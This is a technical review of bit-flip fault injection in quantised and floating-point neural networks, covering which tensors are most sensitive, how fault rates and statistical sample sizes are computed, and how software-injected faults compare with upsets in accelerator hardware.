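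Each trial flipped one random bit in one parameter tensor and measured the change in the network's logits, the scores a classifier gives each label before converting them into probabilities. A tensor's sensitivity was the sum of the squared changes, averaged over 200 trials. A flip in the median bias tensor caused between 65 and 12,000 times the squared change of a flip in the median weight tensor, depending on the network. This means the logits typically moved about 8 to 110 times as far.

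In ResNet18, a flip in a high-precision tensor changed 54% of the network's activations by more than 10% in the median trial, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit tensor. The median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points for flips in high-precision tensors and zero for flips in 8-bit tensors. ResNet18 normally scores 95.9% on CIFAR-10, so one flipped bit in a bias often removed most of its accuracy.

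In a few trials, a bit flip in an 8-bit weight also did serious damage, but these flips were not reliably the ones that changed the most activations. Counting changed activations is therefore a poor way to find the weights that need protection.

The experiment gives biases and weights one flip each, but radiation would not distribute flips this way. The 8-bit tensors hold up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in these networks. At 99.8%, only one random flip in 500 hits a high-precision tensor, and the chance of at least one such hit in 100 random flips is about 18%. Most random flips in a quantised network's parameters are harmless, and a rare few cause nearly all the damage.

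Protecting the stored biases therefore takes little extra memory. If they take up 0.2% of the memory, keeping three copies and taking a majority vote adds 0.4%. This does not protect the accumulators. Abumandour and colleagues tested neither accumulators nor activations, only the values a network stores.

### Program code and scale factors

In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei flipped each bit of a compiled model file in turn and ran each damaged file on real hardware. Such a file contains more than the network's parameters. The network was a small digit classifier with 93.12% accuracy, compiled for AMD-Xilinx's DPU, an accelerator that runs on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs). The file was only 5.8 kilobytes, about 47,000 bits, so they could test each flip on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The board froze so often that they built a separate monitor to reset it automatically.

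About 64% of the flips had no effect on accuracy, and another 15% caused a small loss. The remaining 21% had severe effects. They crashed the program, froze the board, or made the network lose at least a fifth of its accuracy. These outcomes were spread very unevenly over the file.

| Part of the file | Size in bytes | Share of flips with a severe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.33% |
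| Code for the three layers | 1,672 | 22% to 35% |
| Configuration | 1,024 | 13% |
| Text strings, symbols and file footer | 2,540 | 8% to 39% |

Weights and biases account for about 15 of the nearly 10,000 severe bits in the whole file. Gongye and Fei found that the damaging flips among these were in the ten biases of the output layer. Flipping the top bit or the one below it cut accuracy to as little as 46.28%. Each of these biases feeds directly into the score of one digit, so no later layer can mask the error.

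Weight-only corruption would have missed almost every dangerous bit in this file. The proportions may be quite different in large networks, because file footers and text strings grow more slowly than the weights. ResNet18, for example, has about 11 million 8-bit weights, or 11 megabytes. Gongye and Fei found a similar share of severe bits in a second model, but that file was only 10.1 kilobytes.

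The test was repeated on an ordinary processor with the same network saved as TorchScript, a PyTorch format for deployed models. 40% of the flips stopped the program, and only 0.1% caused a severe loss of accuracy. Flips in the biases did less harm than on the DPU, so even the result for the output layer may depend on the implementation.

Scale factors were sensitive to bit flips in both formats. TorchScript stores them next to the weights, but the DPU file seemed to have none. Gongye and Fei found them by compiling several networks with the same architecture and comparing the files. Networks with identical scale factors had identical code, which showed that the compiler had written the scale factors into the instructions. Some of the code flips that ruined accuracy changed scale factors.

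In their scheme, the chip divides the accumulator by an 8-bit scale factor. In their example, the factor is 134 (10000110 in binary), and flipping its top bit leaves 6. Every result then comes out about 22 times too large, and most clip to the ends of the 8-bit range.

An experiment on the larger networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 flipped the top bit of each layer's scale factor, using a quantisation framework that is not tied to any chip. The networks' normal ImageNet accuracy is 72.2% and 77.3% respectively. A single flip reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes in more than half of the cases for ResNet-18 and in 35% for ResNet-50. Flips near the input did more harm than flips near the output. Layers with a residual connection around them were less affected, because the connection carries a correct copy of the data past the damaged layer.

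Gongye and Fei chose the worst bit to flip, so a random flip in a scale factor would do less damage on average. Their result still shows that a layer can depend more on one scale factor than on any single weight.

### Weights against activations

How sensitive activations are compared with other tensors depends on the number format and on how the network uses them. *Exploration of Activation Fault Reliability in Quantized Systolic Array-Based DNN Accelerators*, by Taheri, Cherezova and colleagues, presents a framework that quantises a network, injects transient faults into its activations, and generates the corresponding FPGA accelerator. Designers can use it to compare accuracy, reliability and hardware cost across different quantisations of the same network. In the paper's benchmarks, the choice of quantisation strongly affected all three.

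Experiments on language models give clearer numbers for comparing weights with activations. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran more than 13 million fault injections on models including Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They flipped one or two bits in an activation, or two bits in a weight, because error-correcting memory would repair a single flipped bit in a weight.

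Weight faults did more harm than activation faults. The largest loss, 13.09%, came from weight faults in Qwen2.5-7B on a set of school maths problems. On these problems, 13.28% of the outputs under weight faults contained repeated or meaningless text, against roughly 1% under activation faults. Sun and colleagues traced the errors through the layers to see why. A wrong weight corrupts one column of the layer's output, or one value for every token in the text, and the next layer spreads the error to its whole output. A wrong activation at first affects only one token.

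*Not All Errors Are Equal* compares bit flips in the activations and weights of float16 models and finds that which kind does more damage depends on when the flip occurs. Without faults, three models averaged 83.71% accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Flipping one activation bit while the model produced its first token cut this to 79.47%, but flipping one weight bit at the same stage cut it only to 83.12%. At this stage the model processes just the last token of the question, so every activation belongs to the position that produces the answer.

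On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, weight faults instead did more harm than activation faults. Faults injected while the model read the prompt reduced the average from 42.43% to 38.23% for weights and 40.18% for activations. The model wrote up to 512 tokens, and the damaged weight was used to generate every one, while the activation error lasted for a single step. Weight faults do most harm in long outputs, and activation faults in short answers that depend on one calculation.

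Quantising the weights changes this balance. Sun and colleagues flipped two weight bits at a time in Qwen2.5-7B. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions kept nearly 100% of their fault-free performance, while the bfloat16 version lost noticeably more. They attribute the difference to the limited range of small integers. They quantised the model with GPTQ, which leaves the activations in floating point, so flips in the activations can still cause enormous errors. Activations could well become the more sensitive tensors in such a model, but Sun and colleagues did not test this by injecting activation faults into the quantised versions.

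Some evidence on activation faults comes from a model with a few quantised layers. *Not All Errors Are Equal* identifies the layers that shrink the data at the end of each block as the most fragile part of the models. Running only these layers in 8-bit integers reduced the damage from activation faults in Microsoft's Phi model. Faults lowered its BoolQ score from 84.00% to 79.35% without quantisation, and from 82.93% to 81.74% with it.

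The benefit is smaller than it looks, because the quantised version starts 1.07 points lower. It does better only if faults affect more than about 31% of the answers, a far higher rate than on a normal computer. This kind of protection makes sense for a model that someone wants to quantise anyway.

Abumandour and colleagues tested single bit flips in four language models with 8-bit weights. These models keep a few tensors in higher precision, mainly the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale the data between other operations. Flips in those tensors degraded text prediction much more than flips in the 8-bit weights. In the convolutional networks, too, the most fragile parameters were the few left unquantised, in this case the biases.

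### Disagreements about normalisation and depth

Experiments on language models give conflicting results about where an activation error does the most damage. Sun and colleagues say normalisation layers contain activation errors before they spread, but *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) reports that components followed by normalisation are much less resilient than others.

Normalisation can shrink a faulty value but damage the correct values around it. In a typical language model, this step divides all the values at one token position by their root mean square. If a position has 1,000 values of magnitude 1 and a flip turns one of them into 1,000, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 32. Division reduces the wrong value to about 32, which limits the error. But it also shrinks the other 999 values to about 0.03, so the model loses most of the correct information at that position.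 Whether this counts as containing the fault depends on how much the answer needs that token.

The sources also differ on how a layer's depth affects its sensitivity. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* describes earlier layers as more vulnerable. *Not All Errors Are Equal* finds the last three or four blocks most vulnerable when faults strike during the first token, because few layers remain to correct the error. The differences in that paper are small. On a set of science questions, the Phi model scored between 81.26% and 82.21% with faults in its first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with faults in its last three. Neither finding is a good basis for protecting only some layers without testing the model in question.

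### Training with the fault nodes switched on

The tensors that do the most harm when corrupted are also the hardest to include in fault-aware training, which injects faults while a network learns, hoping it will settle on weights that tolerate them. Vinck and colleagues trained with the same fault nodes they used in their tests. At each point on the accuracy curve, they injected as many faults during training as during the test that followed.

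The exceptions were the bias and accumulator nodes, which they switched off to keep the scale factors stable. During training, their framework sets these factors from batch normalisation, and the worked neuron gives a rough idea of how a flip could disturb them. Its sums represent values around 1, and a flip in bit 30 of the accumulator adds about 537,000. If one of a channel's 1,024 sums has this error, the channel's standard deviation rises to about 16,800. A quantiser that sets its range from that spread would use steps so coarse that every correct value would round to 0.

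Assuming that the hardware protects the 32-bit values, Vinck and colleagues found that training with faults let the CCDF network tolerate over 50% more faults at a 1% loss of accuracy, and let MobileNetV2 tolerate three times as many. They expect the gain to vary with model size and dataset difficulty.

These gains come entirely from the less sensitive tensors. The improvement might be much smaller on a chip with unprotected accumulators, since the network was never trained on the kind of error that harms it most. Accumulators and biases hold 71% of the bits in the example layer, so assuming protection also removes most of the places where a fault could land.

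Vinck and colleagues also report that both versions of each network are equally accurate when there are no faults. This is only weak evidence about whether training with faults lowers fault-free accuracy. They matched the number of training faults to the number of test faults, so the version tested with zero faults would also have been trained with none. A useful check would be to train a network with, say, 50 faults per pass and test it with none. That result matters for a device in space because most of its inferences will be free of faults.

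The gains in the 2024 abstract were much larger, with up to five times as many faults for CCDF and up to 20 times as many for MobileNetV2. From the abstract's baselines of 25 and 50 faults, that would be about 125 and 1,000 faults per inference. The abstract does not mention switching off any nodes. The talk's slides list the unstable scale factors as a problem and hardware protection as the solution, but neither the slides nor the 2025 paper explains why the gains shrank.

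The drop from 20 times to three remains unexplained, but one possible cause is a change in the baseline. If the earlier comparison had exposed the ordinary network to 32-bit flips but shielded the network trained with faults, much of the gain would have come from the shielding. This is a guess. The 2025 figures are better to cite because the paper states which nodes were off.

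## How many faults to inject and how to count them

CCDF tolerated 25 faults per inference and MobileNetV2 tolerated 50, but a count of faults means little without the number of bits they could have hit. Twenty-five flips are a heavy dose for a network with 100,000 bits and a light one for a network with a billion. Vinck and colleagues therefore also plot accuracy against the fault rate:

$$\text{fault rate} = \frac{\text{injected faults per inference}}{\text{vulnerable bits in one forward pass}}$$

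Injected faults are easy to count, but the number of vulnerable bits depends on which bits the experimenter assumes a fault can reach.

### Which bits count as vulnerable

The example layer has 1,479,680 bits across its five fault sites, so ten faults per inference give a fault rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. Someone who flips bits only in the weights would divide the same ten faults by 36,864 bits and get 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times as high. Published fault rates are comparable only if the experiments count the bits of the same tensors.

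Which bits to count depends on the hardware. *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (2024) describes a chip for CERN's Large Hadron Collider that compresses detector data with a network of about 2,000 six-bit weights. The chip finishes each inference in a single 25-nanosecond clock cycle and never stores an activation for longer than that. Its designers therefore treat only the weights, about 12,000 bits, as vulnerable. A chip that needs millions of cycles per inference has to keep activations in memory between layers, so their bits belong in the count.

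The five-module method can also count the same stored bytes twice. In a plain chain of layers, one layer's output is the next layer's input, but the tensor passes through both an o8 node and an i8 node. The example layer's 262,144 output bits are therefore counted again as the next layer's inputs, and random faults hit this tensor twice as often. This is reasonable if the chip holds two copies, for instance one in memory and one in the registers that feed the multipliers. If it holds only one, the user should switch off the i8 nodes in every layer except the first.

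Some experiments leave out bits whose flips rarely change the network's answer. To save time, *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* mostly restricts flips to the sign and exponent, which are 9 of the bits in a 32-bit floating-point number. If mantissa flips never changed an answer, a 10% failure rate over those nine bits would be 2.8% over all 32.

### Drawing over the whole network or one site at a time

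When a program draws ten faults per inference uniformly from all the bits in the example layer, about seven land in accumulators, and a weight fault occurs only once in every four inferences. The resulting accuracy curve is correct if every bit is equally exposed, but it mostly describes accumulator faults and gives almost no information about the weights.

Injecting into one module at a time gives each site its own curve. At a fault rate of 10⁻⁴, the example layer receives about 105 accumulator faults, 3.7 weight faults and 0.1 bias faults per inference. An experiment with a fixed number of faults per inference must inject at least one, so it cannot test this layer's 1,024 bias bits below a rate of about 10⁻³.

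A bit-error rate avoids the problem. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) flips each bit independently at a fixed rate, as in the model of Rahaman and colleagues. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, about one inference in ten has a bias fault. The number of faults varies from run to run, so with an average of one fault per inference, 37% of inferences have no fault and 26% have two or more.

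Fixed counts are more useful for later calculations. Once an experimenter knows the accuracy with exactly 0, 1, 2 and more faults, the accuracy at any average rate is a weighted average of those results, and the weights come from the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

Here λ is the average number of upsets per inference, and P(k) is the probability of exactly k upsets. In a real chip, λ is usually very small.

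### How many upsets one inference receives

Jonckers and colleagues made such an estimate in 2024 for an accelerator with 352 flip-flops, the one-bit cells that make up a chip's registers. They assumed 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per flip-flop per day and a clock of 100 MHz, and they gave the probabilities per clock cycle. Scaling to a whole inference takes one more step. For an inference of ten million cycles, or a tenth of a second, the calculation is:

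| Quantity | Upsets |
|---|---|
| All 352 flip-flops, per day | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Per second | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Per clock cycle | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Per inference of ten million cycles | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

About one inference in 9 billion would have an upset. A device running continuously would go roughly 28 years before its first one, and the probability of two upsets in the same inference is below 10⁻²⁰.

A larger chip has more upsets in total, but usually still no more than one per inference. With a million times as many equally sensitive bits (44 megabytes), the expected number of upsets per inference, λ, rises to about 10⁻⁴, so about one inference in 9,000 has an upset and almost none has two.

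Measurements on real chips support this. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put one of Google's TPU accelerators in a proton beam while it ran a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They saw one silently wrong result per 17 rad of radiation dose. They expect a satellite in low orbit to receive about 150 rad a year behind its shielding, which would cause about nine wrong results a year, or about one in 3 million inferences at one inference per second. This figure excludes upsets that did no visible harm, but even if only one upset in a thousand made a result wrong, there would be about one upset per 3,000 inferences.

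Beam experimenters rely on errors being rare. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) irradiated graphics processors with a neutron flux hundreds of millions of times the natural flux at sea level. They still kept the error rate below one per 1,000 program runs, so that nearly every faulty run had a single cause and they could scale the results down to natural conditions.

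### When many faults are a sensible test

So 25 or 50 flips in one inference is far more than a small chip in orbit would experience. Vinck and colleagues were considering harsher environments, such as particle accelerators, where the upset rate can be many orders of magnitude higher. A large chip running long inferences reaches these counts at a lower upset rate, because λ is proportional to both the number of exposed bits and the running time.

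Errors in unprotected memory build up until the weights are reloaded. ResNet-18's 11 million 8-bit weights occupy 88 million bits. If memory cells were as sensitive as the flip-flops in the estimate above, about 25 of these bits would flip every day, and a device that reloaded its weights once a week would have about 175 wrong bits just before each reload.

A single physical fault can also corrupt several bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor, and fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors recorded changed just one bit of a value. For such faults, an experimenter should say whether "two faults" means two events or two flipped bits. A second flipped bit in the same number may add little damage. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, the Phi language model averaged 63.97 over 13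 benchmarks with one flipped bit in a weight, and 61.92 with two in the same weight.

Injecting many faults can also make a weak effect measurable. If each fault independently changes the answer with a small probability q, the chance that k faults change it is 1 − (1 − q)^k. CCDF lost about 1% of its accuracy at 25 faults, which gives a q of about 1 in 2,500. At that rate, one fault per image would change about four answers among 10,000 test images, too few for a reliable estimate, while 25 faults per image would change about 100.

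The calculation's weak point is its assumption that faults act independently. A network's redundancy may fully compensate for one wrong value but not for 25, in which case the calculation overstates the harm of a single fault. Running the test at 5, 10 and 25 faults would show whether the loss grows in proportion to the number of faults.

### Exhaustive and statistical injection

The most thorough experiment injects every possible fault. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues did this for the weights of two image classifiers in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, holding each bit at 0 and then at 1. ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits, which gives about 17 million faults. Running 10,000 test images for each fault took 37 days. MobileNetV2 has 141 million faults and took 54 days.

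Statistical injection tests a random sample instead. The experimenter chooses an error margin e, say 1 percentage point, and a confidence level, say 99%. If someone repeated the whole campaign many times, the true failure rate would lie within the margin of the estimate in about 99% of the repetitions. The required number of faults is

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2 \cdot \frac{N-1}{t^2 \, p(1-p)}}$$

N is the number of possible faults and p is the probability that a fault causes a failure. The constant t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Since p is unknown before the experiment, the safe choice is p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample. *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper on digital circuits, introduced this approach because published fault-injection results never stated their confidence.

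Once the number of possible faults is large, it barely affects how many need to be injected. At 99% confidence and a 1% margin of error, ResNet-20 needs 16,625 injected faults and MobileNetV2 needs 16,639, although MobileNetV2 has eight times as many possible faults. The margin of error has a far larger effect, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies the sample by almost 100 when the number of possible faults is large.

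A sample large enough for the network as a whole can still be far too small for individual layers. In the ResNet-20 sample, only 27 of the 16,625 faults fell in the first layer. Ruospo and colleagues found that using such a sample to rank layers gave an average error margin per layer of 1.57% for ResNet-20 and 3.28% for MobileNetV2, instead of the intended 1%. The formula requires every fault in the sample to have the same probability of causing a failure, but that probability varies too much between layers and bit positions.

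The five fault sites have the same problem. The table applies the formula to one inference of the example layer, at 99% confidence and a 1% margin of error.

| Site | Possible faults | Faults in one sample of the whole layer | Faults needed for this site alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 36,864 | 410 | 11,466 |
| Biases | 1,024 | 11 | 965 |
| Inputs | 131,072 | 1,458 | 14,766 |
| Accumulators | 1,048,576 | 11,662 | 16,381 |
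| Outputs | 262,144 | 2,915 | 15,648 |

Eleven bias faults are useless for judging the biases. With only 1,024 possible bias faults, the sensible choice is to inject all of them.

### Margins that are too wide for rare failures

A 5% margin of error is common in published work, but it suits only frequent failures. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, gives the example of an estimated failure rate of 0.16%. With a 5% margin, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16%.

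Injecting faults in rounds reduces the number needed. On ResNet-20, a first round of 670 faults, planned with the cautious p = 0.5, gave a failure rate of 1.32% with an error margin of 1.14%. With that estimate of p in place of 0.5, the formula gave only 206 more faults to inject. The combined result was 1.28% ± 0.98% after 876 faults instead of 16,625, compared with 1.16% from the exhaustive campaign.

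The margin of error meets the 1% target, but the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.26%, so the highest plausible rate is more than seven times the lowest. For a margin of 0.1%, the same method needed about 70,000 faults, compared with 1.5 million when p was fixed at 0.5. A designer who has to show that failures are rare needs the larger campaign that a 0.1% margin requires.

The formula also requires independent trials. The weight-fault experiments in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* ran 500,000 inferences but used only 500 independent sets of faults. Inferences that share a set are not independent, because faults that spoil the result for one image tend to spoil it for others. With p = 0.5 and 99% confidence, 500 trials give a margin of error of nearly 6%.

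Accumulating faults also breaks the independence assumption. Guimarães and colleagues, who add weight flips until a prediction changes, applied the formula to each layer, with N as the layer's number of bits. They set p to 0.5 because a failure may come from a combination of flips, so the p of a single fault cannot be measured. That choice does not make successive flips independent, so their margins of error are rough at best.

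### Why activation faults are harder to sample

A weight keeps its value from image to image, but an accumulator holds a different sum each time, so flipping the same accumulator bit can be harmless for one image and harmful for another. The experiment therefore has to sample combinations of accumulator bits and images. With 10,000 images, the example layer has about 10 billion of these combinations, compared with 36,864 weight bits.

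This makes exhaustive testing of activations impractical for all but small networks. It also makes the sample size harder to reduce. Ruospo and colleagues reduced their weight samples by estimating p for each bit position from the stored weights, without running the network. The same estimate for activations requires first running the dataset through the network and recording the values.

In a statistical campaign, the penalty for injecting into activations can disappear, because the sample size hardly depends on N, the number of possible faults. Bires and colleagues applied this method to ResNet8 and needed 740,354 injections for activations and 753,050 for weights. The weight campaign took twice as long.

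### TreeFI

*TreeFI*, a five-step method that Bires and colleagues built for 32-bit floating-point networks, sorts values before injecting any faults. This reduces the sample, because random sampling wastes many injections on values for which the outcome is nearly certain.

1. Run the fault-free network on a set of images and make a histogram of each layer's activations. For weight faults, the histogram comes straight from the stored weights.
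2. For each layer and bit position, divide the values into intervals in which the flip changes the value by a similar amount. A regression tree, a simple model that splits a range wherever the average changes sharply, finds the boundaries. This needs no faulty runs. For the top exponent bit, a natural boundary is a magnitude of 2, since smaller values explode and larger ones shrink to almost nothing.
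3. Give each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1. The score is 0.5 when the typical change equals a chosen multiple of the largest normal value in the layer (10 times, in the main activation experiments). It approaches 0 for much smaller changes and 1 for much larger ones.
4. Share out the injections in proportion to W√(r(1 − r)), where W is the fraction of values that fall in the interval.
5. Inject the faults, measure the failure rate in each interval, and average these rates with the weights W.

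Suppose that 90% of a layer's values fall in an interval with r = 0.01 and the other 10% in one with r = 0.5. The formula assigns 64% of the injections to the common interval and 36% to the rare one. If faults cause a failure 0.1% of the time in the common interval and 40% of the time in the rare one, weighting each rate by its interval's share of the values gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.1%. Dividing total failures by total injections would give about 14%, because the sample over-represents the rare interval.

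Bires and colleagues checked *TreeFI* on ResNet8, where they could inject all 9,437,184 activation faults in their fault list, using 5,000 images. *TreeFI* needed 34,934 injections, about 270 times fewer. Its average error stayed within the 1% target and, around the most vulnerable layers and bits, was smaller than the errors of the two methods from Ruospo and colleagues.

The table compares *TreeFI* with the one-step method of Ruospo and colleagues, at a 1% error margin and 99% confidence. RepVGG-A0 is a convolutional image classifier, and DeiT-Tiny is a small transformer for the same task.

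| Campaign | One-step method | *TreeFI* |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, activations | 740,354 faults, 7 h 13 min | 34,934 faults, 28 min |
| RepVGG-A0, activations | 1,812,919 faults, 26 h 46 min | 103,552 faults, 1 h 41 min |
| ResNet8, weights | 753,050 faults, 14 h 34 min | 79,426 faults, 1 h 30 min |
| RepVGG-A0, weights in 10 layers | 1,108,540 faults, 34 h 27 min | 62,063 faults, 1 h 55 min |
| DeiT-Tiny, weights in 6 layers | 310,446 faults, 100 h 55 min | 48,465 faults, 15 h 46 min |

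On average, *TreeFI* needed 44.9 times fewer injections than the one-step method for activations, over five networks, and 11.2 times fewer for weights, over three. Weight values vary less, so the intervals reduce the number of injections less. The three transformers, with reductions of 48 to 72 times, raise the activation average. For these networks, Bires and colleagues calculated how many faults the one-step method would need. With that method, the first three layers of DeiT-Tiny alone took 111 hours, while *TreeFI* finished the whole network in under seven.

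The risk score is only a guess about which flips matter, and a bad guess leads to too few injections where they are needed. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings of the score on ResNet8, and 28 of them missed the 1% target for at least one layer and bit. All the settings with a gentle transition between low and high risk, like the one in their main experiments, met the target. This check required the exhaustive results, which a user with a large network will not have.

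### What would change for 8-bit integers

Bires and colleagues expect the method to work for quantised integers but leave testing to future work. In its present form, the method would probably save much less. The size of an integer error does not depend on the original value, so the regression tree would have nothing to split.

The effect of a flip still depends on the original value, especially in an accumulator. A better version for integers would group sums by how much the flip changes the output after requantisation and ReLU. For bit 20 of the worked neuron's finished sum, it would split the values at zero, because ReLU masks the flip when the sum is negative.

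With integers, unlike floats, the experimenter can also skip some injections. When the correct output of the neuron in the worked example is inside the 8-bit range, flipping any one bit from 16 to 30 of the finished sum gives the same clipped output. The experimenter can therefore inject one of these fifteen faults and count its result fifteen times.

### What counts as a failure

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues sort the results of a fault into three classes. A masked fault has no effect on the output. A detected unrecoverable error crashes the program or the system. Silent data corruption means the program finishes normally with a wrong output and no warning. They call a silent corruption tolerable if it changes the network's final numbers but not its classification or detected objects, and critical if it changes the classification or detected objects too. In their beam tests, up to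 61% of the errors were critical.

A tolerable corruption might raise a classifier's winning score from 9.1 to 9.4 without changing the predicted label. The higher score matters if a later program uses it, for instance to send uncertain cases to a person.

Accuracy is the share of images that the faulty network labels correctly. The share of changed predictions is the share of images that the faulty network labels differently from the fault-free one, whatever the true label. Suppose a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right, and faults change 300 predictions. If 200 of these go from right to wrong, 40 from wrong to right and 60 from one wrong label to another, accuracy falls by 1.6 points, from 90% to 88.4%, although 3% of the predictions changed. Accuracy measures how useful the device remains to a user, while changed predictions, which *TreeFI* counts, measure the disturbance more directly.

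With persistent weight faults, the experimenter must also decide whether to count faults or images. Guimarães and colleagues stop at the first mismatch, so they would count a flip that changes one prediction in 10,000 as a failure. Averaging over images gives the same flip a failure rate of 0.01%.

A designer can estimate wrong answers per year by multiplying the upsets per year by the share of upsets that change an answer. The 352 flip-flops in the estimate by Jonckers and colleagues receive about 0.036 upsets a year. With CCDF's rough figure of one changed answer per 2,500 faults, that gives about one wrong answer in 70,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the injected faults hit the same bits in the same proportions as the upsets do, and CCDF spread its faults evenly over all its tensor bits.

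## How well tensor-level faults match faults in hardware

An estimate of wrong answers per year is reliable only to the extent that the injected faults match the upsets in the chip. A fault node flips a bit in a tensor, whereas upsets in the chip occur in registers, each of which holds many different values during one inference, and in the circuits that direct those values. The accumulator tensor contains only finished sums. It omits the partial sums, how long each value stayed in a register, and the signals that control the arithmetic.

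### A flip halfway through a sum

Let A_k be the running sum in the accumulator after k of the n products:

$$A_k = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i x_i$$

If a particle flips bit j at that moment, the register holds A_k + δ. Here δ is +2^j or −2^j, depending on the bit's old value. The chip then adds the remaining products, none of which depends on the accumulator:

$$A_k + \delta + \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} w_i x_i = A_n + \delta$$

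The size of the error is the same whenever the bit flips during the sum, but its sign depends on the timing. An o32 node flips bits only in finished sums, so it always reproduces the size of the error but sometimes gives it the wrong sign.

The direction of the error matters because ReLU outputs 0 after a large downward error but not after a large upward one. For flips in the high bits, the node therefore gives the wrong result when the running sum and the finished sum have opposite signs. If a chip adds the worked neuron's products in the order third, second, first, fourth, the accumulator holds 100, −900, −1500, 500 and finally 2000. A flip in bit 20 while it holds −1500 makes the finished sum −1,046,576, and the neuron outputs 0. The same flip in the finished sum makes the neuron output 127.

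Overflow is an exception, because the result then depends on how the accumulator handles it. Suppose the running sum is 1500 and the remaining products add up to −3500, so the correct sum is −2000. Flipping the sign bit turns 1500 into −2,147,482,148, and the remaining products take it below the lowest 32-bit integer. If the accumulator wraps around, it ends at 2,147,481,648, the same value that flipping the sign bit of the finished sum would give, and the neuron outputs 127 after ReLU. If it stops at its lower limit, the neuron outputs 0.

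A PyTorch tool could simulate faults in partial sums. It would draw a random k along with the bit address, recompute A_k for that one output value, look up bit j, and add or subtract 2^j in the finished integer. This takes little computation, at most 144 multiplications per fault for the example layer. However, the programmer must know the order in which the chip adds the products, which depends on its design.

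### A weight that is wrong until the next reload

In a weight-stationary systolic array, each multiply-and-add unit keeps one weight in a register while a stream of inputs passes through. The chip then loads the next weight. A flip in that register corrupts every product the unit computes until the reload, but the weight in memory stays correct.

Suppose the chip computes the example layer's 1,024 output positions in four blocks of 256 and reloads the weights for each block. If a weight register flips after 100 positions of the second block, the remaining 156 positions of that block are wrong in one output channel, and the other 868 positions are correct.

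| Simulated fault | Output values it can change in the example layer |
|---|---|
| Flip in the stored weight | up to 1,024, for every image until a reload |
| Flip through the w8 node | up to 1,024, for one inference |
| Flip in the weight register of this array | up to 256, for one inference |
| Flip in the accumulator | 1, for one inference |

A flip in the register at a random moment corrupts 128 positions on average, an eighth as many as a flip at the w8 node would. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) describe this mismatch in *Thales* as a basic error in software injection. A program that flips a weight corrupts every output that depends on it, while the chip corrupts only the outputs computed from the register before its next reload.

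Software can imitate the effect if the programmer knows the reload schedule. It runs the layer once with the correct weight and once with the flipped one, then copies the faulty values into the clean output only at the affected positions.

The pattern changes in an output-stationary array, where each unit keeps its own running sum and the weights move from unit to unit. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulated an 8×8 array of this kind, with weights travelling from left to right. Flips in the first columns were the most likely to damage the layer's output, because more units then used the faulty weight. In the last column only one unit uses it, and if that unit multiplies it by zero, the fault has no effect.

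### Faults in control signals

Some registers hold no data at all. In Gemmini, the open-source array that Tonetto and colleagues simulated, each unit has two control bits.

The "valid" bit marks arriving data as real, so if it flips to 0, the unit skips one multiplication. The neuron in the worked example would give 13 instead of 10 if it missed its second product, −600. With signed 8-bit inputs, a skipped product changes the sum by at most 16,384, the same limit as for a weight flip. A program can reproduce this fault by leaving one product out of one sum.

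The "propag" bit makes a unit replace its accumulator value with that of the unit above it, which should happen only while the chip loads biases or reads out results. If the bit flips to 1 during the computation, the unit loses its running sum and takes its neighbour's. The flipped bit then travels down the column and causes the same error in each unit below. One flip in the top row of an 8×8 array can corrupt eight outputs, so the upper rows were more critical when Tonetto and colleagues injected these faults into ResNet50. No single bit flip in a tensor reproduces this effect.

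Other control registers generate memory addresses or decide the order of operations for the whole chip. A fault there usually crashes the accelerator. Tyagi and colleagues counted crashes for four networks and found that between 4.79% and 7.13% of transient faults caused one.

More recently, Cai, Kiamarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Faults Are Equal*, injected 100,000 faults into an RTL model of a cluster of vector processors running matrix multiplications. They separated wrong data from mismatches in control signals that could freeze the system. Among faults that had any effect, at least 91% of bit flips in registers and memory corrupted data, as did at least 86% of brief voltage pulses in the logic between registers.

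These numbers support Vinck and colleagues' decision to concentrate on the data path, with two reservations. Cai and colleagues checked for errors at the boundaries of hardware modules, so some of the wrong data might never have changed a network's answer. "Wrong data" also includes errors in several values at once, which a single flip in a tensor does not imitate.

### Flipping registers in a simulated accelerator

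Jonckers and colleagues have published two simulations of a systolic array. In the 2024 study, they flipped bits in eight groups of registers, in arrays from 2×2 to 8×8 units, over 10 million iterations with random inputs. Requantisation and ReLU masked many of the flips, and the largest errors came from the 32-bit registers. Because the inputs were random, the study could measure the size of the errors but not how often they would change a trained network's answer.

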